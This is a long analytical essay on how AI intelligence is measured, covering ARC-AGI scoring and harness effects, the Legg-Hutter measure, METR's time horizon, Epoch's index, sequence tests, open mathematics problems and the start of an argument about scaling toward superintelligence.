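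An answer earns credit only if every cell is right, and the solver gets two attempts. The score is the percentage of test grids solved. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with the next.

That didn't prevent other shortcuts. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit that now runs the tests, reports that the winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by brute force. It tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made rapid progress.

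ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids and the scoring but made the rules harder to find. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that a shape stands for an instruction. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click, and must discover what each control does and what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

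The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

If the human figure for a level is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, the machine earns 25 percent for that level. Official tests stop the machine when it has used five times the human number of actions, so a completed level earns at least 4 percent and a machine that needs more actions earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the fifth level has five times the weight of the first. A machine that finishes only the first three levels, using twice the human number of actions, gets 10 percent for the game, and one that finishes all five at that rate gets 25 percent. A score of 30 percent therefore doesn't mean that a machine solved 30 percent of the games.

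The rule gives a little extra credit for beating the human figure. The paper's text caps a level's score at 115 percent, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132 percent. Under either version, no game can contribute more than 100 percent to the total.

The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a machine can reason for any length of time between moves without losing credit. The score also ignores everything the machine learned before the test, although experience is one of the two terms on the bottom of Chollet's fraction. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this omission has already distorted results on the older versions. While solving a puzzle from a grid of plain digits, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC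 uses, though nobody had told the model so. Its training data must have included ARC material or something very like it. A developer could go much further and buy skill, in Chollet's sense, by generating millions of similar puzzles and training a model on the solutions.

### What people actually score

The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. The Foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, and dropped the games that didn't meet this standard. Most people who tried a given game may still have failed. A typical successful attempt took about eight minutes.

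OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the 25 public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate isn't surprising, since testers get no points for levels they don't finish, and the human standard for each level is roughly the median performance of those who completed it.

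The same problem affects the earlier versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives human scores of 97 and 98 percent for ARC-AGI-1, but these come from two people. When LeGris and colleagues (2024) gave the public puzzles to 1,729 people online, the average on the harder set was 64 percent. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested more than 400 people and kept puzzles that at least two of them had solved.

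In March, a model that scored half a percent was still far behind ordinary people, but by about 48 points rather than 100 if OpenAI's estimate is close.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

o3 scored 3.0 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 test in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent, and ARC Prize had also verified a score of 54 percent for a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers. The best score in July 2026 was 92.5 percent. The table lists scores for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, with most dates and scores taken from ARC Prize's *Results*.

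| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.5% | Standard, with an earlier prompt |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% | Not stated |
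| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.0% | Not stated |

The later scores may not be comparable with the standard ones. ARC Prize's list shows Astra at 99.95 percent, close to its result with the Provider Adapter harness, so the list may use that harness for other models too. The March figure may also be too low. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Foundation rewrote its prompt to invite models to carry information forward, but didn't retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt might have raised their scores, though probably not to anywhere near 30 percent.

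Doing well on one version of the test doesn't guarantee doing well on the next. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solved four-fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which almost no model could solve eighteen months earlier, but then scored under 3 percent on the games in the next version. Either ARC-AGI-2 measures a narrower ability than its designers hoped, or developers have learned to train for it.

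### Two harnesses, one model

Astra scored 62.7 percent in one test and 99.9 percent in another on the same private games, because the software around the model allowed it to remember different things in each test.

The standard harness gives the model the game as text, and the model replies with an action and, optionally, notes. The harness passes those notes on to the next turn but deletes the model's private reasoning. In July, OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move and gradually lost access to the record of its early moves.

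The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, in a form that testers can't read. When the record gets too long, the adapter uses the model's own software to condense it, a step called compaction. OpenAI uses both features in its ordinary products. When the company turned them on for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, still below the estimated human average.

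The effect was larger with Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists its scores at six levels of private reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2 percent) than with a little (17.5 percent). Perhaps a model that can't reason in private does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

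ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. It also expects a future AGI to manage with only its own notes. OpenAI replies that a benchmark always tests a model together with its settings, so it might as well use the settings that customers get. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* accepts that reply but notes that the benchmark's purpose is to test the model alone.

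A model can only play a game through a harness, the software that passes it the screen and decides what it remembers. The choice of harness should depend on the comparison. Identical conditions are useful for ranking models from different companies. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because it doesn't discard the model's reasoning after every move, and the human testers could remember theirs. But the testers saw a picture while the model read rows of symbols, and the Provider Adapter doesn't remove that difference.

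A harness can also supply the intelligence that the test is meant to measure, so that the score mostly reflects the skill of the people who wrote the software. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize illustrated this with a "Human Intelligence Harness" that contained as much human strategy as possible. It scored 95.3 percent on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

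TNW's headline goes too far, because the Provider Adapter harness gave Astra a better memory but no strategies for the games. Astra still had to work those out itself. TNW is right that the widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent mixes two harnesses. With the same harness for both models, the increase was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that machines that could finish the games would still need much more exploration than people, and says it was wrong. For each game, Astra recorded the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the next few moves in a compressed notation of its own.

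People still cost much less than AI systems. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Counting actions doesn't show such differences in efficiency, which can be large. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on all three versions, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

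### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that its score was too close to the maximum for the test to measure further improvement. That is true of its score in the Provider Adapter but not in the standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying at the launch that people may look back and decide that AGI arrived "about this time", perhaps with this model. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and said it was already considering what its next tests should measure.

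People who think AGI has arrived can object that Chollet and his colleagues release a harder test whenever a machine passes the last one. Their own paper calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target".

Defenders of these tests can reply that passing one may be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that fails at a game ordinary people learn in eight minutes doesn't meet that definition, but one that succeeds may still lack other skills. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its position after seeing Astra's score.

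This reply is sound, but it doesn't allow a critic to treat success as meaningless. If failing a test counts against AGI, passing it has to count in favour, at least a little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is AGI, that any AGI would pass, and that half of all lesser models would pass too. If the model passes, the chance should rise to 33 percent:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

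If only one lesser model in twenty could pass, the chance should rise to 83 percent. People disagree mainly about how easily a machine without general intelligence could pass. Aguilera Briones worries that ARC measures aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle, in which case such a machine could pass quite easily. ARC Prize concedes that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The games also last only minutes, so a perfect score is no evidence that a machine could learn a job over a year.

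Another reason for caution is that the Foundation looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* puts it. Choosing tasks this way helps find gaps in AI's abilities, but it is a poor way to estimate how many remain. Someone could just as easily build a test that people would fail by choosing tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people.

When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In principle, this answers the charge that new versions of the test move the goalposts, since each version is another attempt to find such tasks. But designers who have found none can always ask for more time. It would be fairer to announce beforehand how many designers will look, for how long, and what they will conclude if they find none.

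A critic who finds a task that machines fail should also check whether they still fail it with a fairer harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July partly because the harness kept deleting its reasoning, so the score was weaker evidence than it seemed that the model couldn't learn a simple game.

ARC-AGI-3 can't establish superintelligence because, like the tests of human mental abilities, it has a maximum score and a comparison sample of ordinary people. GPT-6.2 would have received the same 100 percent if it had needed only a tenth as many actions. Astra beat most of the public, but nobody knows how it would do against the best living puzzle solvers.

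## How can intelligence be measured above the human range?

ARC-AGI-3 would still have a maximum score even if the best human puzzle solvers set its standard. Measuring intelligence above the human range requires a scale that isn't based on people's results. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The Legg-Hutter score applies in principle to a person, a fly or a computer program.

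### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will come up heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a capable agent will notice after a while and may change its guess.

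The score adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer program could run:

Legg-Hutter score = sum over all computable environments of (2^(−K) × expected total reward)

The total reward in any environment is at most 1. K, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it by repeating one instruction. A trillion random digits have a high K because no program much shorter than the digits is likely to print them. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight in the sum.

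The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Only 10 counts as correct on an IQ test, so people already score higher by preferring simple rules.

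An environment that is simple to describe can still be hard. The rules of Go fit into a short program, but playing Go well is very difficult. An enormously complicated environment can be easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Environments like Go make it possible for an agent to score far above the human level.

Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it could only play chess. They argue that a crude program that records which actions have led to reward would outscore it by gaining a little in a huge range of environments. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Calling a machine superhuman would therefore require calculating the score for people as well as for the machine.

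### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. Before each move, it considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen. It gives simpler environments more weight and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. A specialised program can beat AIXI at a particular task, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but no agent can achieve a higher average score under these weights.

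Nobody can build AIXI or calculate a Legg-Hutter score exactly. To find K for an environment, a researcher would have to find a program that produces it and check that no shorter program does. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the ones that do. The researcher may find shorter programs that work but can't, in general, confirm that one is the shortest.

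In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated scores for some simple learning programs by testing them on a sample of environments. They also warned that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

*Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as a quantity that nobody can calculate, and defends this by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they used a fixed list of tests instead, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, someone could build an AI system that passed a fixed set of benchmarks without being intelligent.

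### How the choice of computer changes the winner

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Chess, for example, takes very few bits to describe in a language with a built-in chessboard. Legg and Hutter therefore define K relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer with its own language, and the choice of machine can change which agent scores higher.

Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A succeeds in the first and fails in the other two, while agent B does the reverse. The second reference machine swaps the complexities of the first and third environments.

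| Environment | Who succeeds | K on machine 1 | Weight | K on machine 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 5 bits | 0.031 |
| Second | B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0.125 |
| Third | B | 5 bits | 0.031 | 2 bits | 0.25 |

On machine 1, A wins by 0.25 to 0.156. On machine 2, B wins by 0.375 to 0.031, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter reply that K is nearly independent of the machine. Any reference machine can run programs written for another with a translator of fixed length, and a 100-bit translator adds almost nothing to a program of a billion bits. But the score weights each environment by 2^(−K), so a 100-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. These changes don't average out, because environments with short programs dominate the sum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments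 have a K above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those with a K of 100 or less.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how extreme the effect can be. They show how to choose a machine that gives a weight of 0.999 to a single environment, in which the first action determines all future reward. The action that AIXI would take leads to zero reward forever, and any other action leads to the maximum. AIXI, the perfect agent on the original machine, then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With other choices of machine, a program that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

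These machines are obviously contrived, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes them. A rule could require a short translator between the contrived machine and an ordinary one. The machine in the example would pass in one direction, since it can run any ordinary program with about ten extra bits (2^(−10) ≈ 0.001). Someone must also decide what counts as an ordinary machine, so the rule still depends on a choice of machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to find a natural machine by comparing how short a program machines need to simulate one another. It failed because the calculation has no stable answer.

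The choice matters much less for pure prediction. A program that predicts a sequence receives the correct answer after each prediction, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. But an agent that wrongly expects an action to be disastrous may never try it, and so never get the evidence that would show the mistake.

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) repeats that a suitable machine can make any software agent optimal. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) blames this problem on the idea of intelligent software, because software does nothing until hardware interprets it. Bennett would instead treat the whole system as part of its environment. This objection is weaker against tests of real systems, because their results always come from particular software running on particular hardware.

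*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. This seems right if the aim is to measure practical ability. A coin-guessing game takes a shorter program to describe than running a hospital does, but that doesn't make it more important.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score more modestly in their 2026 paper. They describe a continuum that runs from AGI through ASI to AIXI, and say they don't mean the score literally. They set their ASI threshold separately, by comparison with a large organisation of experts. They accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggest that developers could address this by training on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

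AIXI is a method of learning, so even on this looser reading, Genewein and colleagues would compare it with the whole process of building and training a model. A finished model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data. The continuum is a reason to think that intelligence doesn't have to stop at the human level, but nobody can say where people or current models fall on it.

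### Learning speed instead of generality

Some researchers would give up on generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that even people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is good at chess only by human standards, since a programmer can write software that beats him without much difficulty.

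Goldfeder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the field's goal. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. The group would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

They call the Legg-Hutter definition "not feasible" because a system with finite resources can't be strong at everything computable. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. The Legg-Hutter score gives more weight to simple problems, so some methods can do better overall, and an agent can score well without being strong everywhere. Their argument works better as engineering advice. They doubt that a machine that has to both predict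 protein structures and fold laundry will match the best specialist at either task, unless it contains specialised parts.

Demis Hassabis objected in December 2025 that this kind of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis thinks the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of each and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, and a machine doesn't have to be universal to be far more capable than people.

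Learning speed is an appealing measure above the human range because it has no maximum. If people need 100 hours to learn a task, one machine might need an hour and another a minute. But a machine can learn a task in less time than a person and still need far more practice, as AlphaGo Zero did. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks have enough "utility" to count, and that choice could decide whether a system qualifies.

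### Predicting well and profiting from it

To cover both people and machines, Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". A weather-forecasting program doesn't qualify because it gains nothing from its forecasts. In one example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out at harvest time. Both made the same prediction, but the second person is more intelligent on this definition because they benefited more from it.

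Chen divides prediction into two kinds. Spontaneous prediction means imagining possible events without outside prompting and revising their probabilities as new information arrives. Reactive prediction is fast and relies on recognising patterns, as when a person jumps out of the way of a truck. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability", which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be.

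He suggests testing people and machines in simulated worlds. A laundry robot, for example, could predict the best time to hang out the washing, and the tester would measure how wet the clothes were at the end. The simulated weather determines the right answer, so nobody has to know it in advance, which would make the test useful for machines that know more than their examiners. A particular simulation can still have a ceiling, though, because two robots whose clothes always come out dry would get the same score.

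Chen doesn't give a formula for combining accuracy with benefit, so his definition can't rank two machines when one predicts better and the other benefits more. He also argues that today's AI can't yet be scored because it lacks spontaneous prediction or gainability. That claim is doubtful for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which planned ahead in the ARC-AGI-3 games and used its plans to win them. Chen could answer that the game supplied the goal, but then a machine could outperform every expert at every task people gave it and still have no measurable intelligence.

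### METR's time horizon

In practice, researchers mostly extend measures that began with people. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

METR first collects tasks, mainly in software, and pays skilled people to do many of them so that it can record their times. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates success to human working time:

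chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ time horizon)^s)

The number s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it from the results. If s is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The model's horizon would be only 15 minutes if the required success rate were 80 percent.

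METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set contains few tasks that long, so a handful of successes or failures can change the estimate greatly. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50 percent, and the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay people for weeks of work on each one. People also vary more in how they approach a month-long project than in how they approach a ten-minute fix.

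Adding more long tasks wouldn't turn METR's time horizon into a measure of superintelligence, because the horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and a task that no person can finish has no human time. A model with a one-year horizon could do the work a competent professional does in a year, and nothing beyond that. It might still be extremely valuable, particularly if it finished that work in an afternoon.

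### Epoch's open-ended scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids human times with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks, a technique that Genewein and colleagues call "benchmark stitching". It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. In simplified form:

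expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. If a model scores 73 percent on an old benchmark and 27 percent on a new one, its ability is one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is two units harder. A later model that scores 95 percent on the old benchmark and 73 percent on the new one is two units ahead of the first model, even though it has nearly saturated the old benchmark. Epoch can extend the scale again by adding a third, even harder benchmark.

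Epoch puts GPT-5 at 150 on its index and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The index's zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, so these scores don't mean that Astra is 11 percent more capable. No score on the index marks where superintelligence begins. Epoch could place people on the index by giving them the same benchmarks, but it would first have to decide whether to test individuals or teams of specialists.

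The scale is open-ended only while someone can supply harder benchmarks that some models partly solve. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, its difficulty could be anywhere above their abilities. More generally, Hernández-Orallo (2026) argues in *Artificiality's First Exam* that measures based on a population of test-takers can't give the difficulty of a problem that nobody has solved.

Answer keys also become unreliable. Specialists write the original problems and supply the answers for FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch reported that a revision had addressed errors in 42 percent of all the problems. By September, AI models had solved all 43 problems in the corrected top tier at least once, so the tier can no longer separate the best models. Its replacement will need specialists who can write harder problems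 with fewer mistakes.

### Starting from the answer

An examiner can set problems they can't solve by starting with the answer. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, so someone who can't factor the product can still set the problem and mark it. Hernández-Orallo used the same principle to build C-test ONE, in which the examiner generates a sequence from a chosen rule and the model has to continue it.

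The original C-test, from 1998, used letter series. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. In 2007, Legg and Hutter thought the C-test was the only usable test derived from a formal definition of intelligence.

The new test uses a language model as its reference machine, so a rule can be an ordinary phrase. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", for example, produces Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The difficulty of a problem has two parts:

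difficulty in bits = bits needed to state the rule, given the visible terms + log₂(fragments of text needed to apply it)

The first part is small if the model assigns the rule a high probability after seeing the terms. If that probability is about one in a billion, stating the rule takes 30 bits. If applying the rule takes 1,024 fragments of text, that adds 10 bits, for a total of 40. Each extra bit doubles the work of a systematic search for the rule. Counting the work of applying the rule also avoids the problem of programs that run forever.

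Hernández-Orallo rejects a sequence if rules of similar length fit it but continue it differently. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this check because it could continue with c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice.

A small model with 14 billion parameters could certify very hard problems because it only had to apply the rule. Hernández-Orallo gave a set of these problems to twelve models, which did worse as the calculated difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.79). The certified difficulty extended about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model, which the paper labels GPT5Sol. The test could therefore still distinguish between models that had overtaken both GPT5Sol and the people who wrote the test.

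The models' abilities on this test correlated at 0.76 with their positions on Epoch's index. That is encouraging, but with at most twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The calculated difficulty is also only an upper limit, since the search may have missed an easier rule. And a different language model could assign different numbers of bits, so the choice of reference machine still matters. Hernández-Orallo openly chooses one that favours human culture.

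The test also covers only one kind of task. Legg and Hutter criticised the original C-test for asking the machine to observe a pattern without acting in the world, and wrote that real success takes more than being "an insightful spectator". The same criticism applies to the new version, because a machine far better than everyone at finding hidden rules might still be poor at running a company.

### Problems that nobody has solved

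A machine can also attempt problems that people have tried and failed to solve. FrontierMath includes some of these open problems, several of them from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of unsolved questions when he died in 1996. Open problems have no answer key. A computer can check proposed answers to some of them directly, for instance by testing whether a set of numbers has the required property, but others need a proof.

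A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that "open" there only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done useful work by finding published papers in which people had already solved the problems.

OpenAI has since made much larger claims. In September 2026, it said an unreleased model had settled a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. Genewein and colleagues describe OpenAI's result as a blow-up proof for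 the "forced" problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The prize rules allow such a force only if it is smooth and meets other conditions.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a computer language for mathematics, but the company warned that results without such proofs might contain errors, so the manuscripts don't all deserve the same confidence. The Clay Institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the Navier-Stokes prize, and OpenAI's claim can't meet those conditions before late 2028. Genewein and colleagues also mention refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain computations must take, but call them only "candidate" refutations.

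A Lean proof is strong evidence because a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The checker doesn't need insight, so it can verify a proof that no person could have found. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. For example, Lean defines division by zero as zero, so a careless formal statement can be easier to prove than the intended theorem. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important.

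A correct proof of a new theorem isn't necessarily superhuman, since mathematicians publish thousands of new theorems every year. Hernández-Orallo notes that the difficulty of an open problem stays uncertain until someone solves it. Some problems also remain open because few people have tried them. The best evidence of superhuman ability would be a checked solution to a problem that many leading mathematicians had worked on for decades, such as the Clay Institute's Navier-Stokes question.

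One such solution would show that the machine outdid those mathematicians on that problem. To show that it is better at mathematics in general, researchers would also need to know how often it fails. Seven hundred good results would be much stronger evidence if they came from a thousand attempts rather than a million. An outside group could choose and publish a list of open problems in advance, then report every attempt.

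### Ten tasks from Marcus and Brundage

Most intellectual work has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Their list is a useful contrast with the mathematical scores because the tasks are achievements that people already recognise and differ widely in how they could be checked.

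| Task, in brief | What could check it |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Viewers' judgement |
| Understand a new novel beyond its literal text | Readers' judgement |
| Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts | Sources for the facts, readers for the rest |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | The game's own score |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Court records for the cases, lawyers for the rest |
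| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Software tests, though they can miss bugs |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | Critics and readers |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | Critics and audiences |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Experiments, then years of use by other scientists |
| Turn any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | A proof checker, and a person to compare the statements |

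No official count is due until the end of 2027. Recent results come close to some of the tasks without clearly completing them. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games faster than most people, but those games are far smaller than the range of commercial video games. The Lean proofs among OpenAI's manuscripts show that AI can write long formal proofs, but turning any existing proof into Lean is a broader task than formalising selected results. A confirmed solution to the full Navier-Stokes problem would be a strong candidate for the discovery task if judges accepted mathematics as science.

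The coding task shows how much the exact conditions matter. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI converted Bun, a software package of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is fifty times the length Marcus and Brundage asked for, but the original program already specified in detail what the new one had to do. Marcus and Brundage's task starts from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert.

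Strategy is even harder to check than code. A company's board can see whether a plan worked, but not what would have happened under a different plan, and luck affects both outcomes. If a machine's strategic decisions succeeded 60 percent of the time and the best human's succeeded 50 percent of the time, a tester would need nearly 400 comparable decisions from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few chief executives make that many major decisions in a career. Forecasting is easier to check because the outcomes eventually become known and a forecaster can make hundreds of predictions a year, but it is only one part of good judgement.

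A machine that did all ten tasks would match outstanding people in ten areas but wouldn't have to surpass them, since people win Pulitzers, Oscars and Nobel Prizes every year. To call its writing superhuman, critics would have to recognise a novel as far better than the best that people have written. Readers can often recognise a better book than they could write, but critics might rate a machine that had learned what pleases them as highly as one with deeper insight. If they disagreed about whether a machine's novel was a masterpiece or merely strange, there would be no independent way to tell who was right.

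## Does scaling lead inevitably to superintelligence?

Ability above the human level is hard to measure, but developers can count the computation that goes into an AI system. That figure has grown steadily for more than a decade, and the strongest argument that ASI is inevitable starts from it:

- Developers will keep using more computation.
- A model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as computation grows.
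- A model that predicts text better can do more kinds of mental work.
- Nothing stops the improvement at the human level.
- Nobody halts the work.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 59 percent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), which is far from inevitable. But someone who rejects one of the claims about scaling can still expect ASI, because engineers might build it another way.

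### Ten times more effective compute a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. They multiply three yearly factors:

growth = cheaper hardware × higher investment × better algorithms = 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

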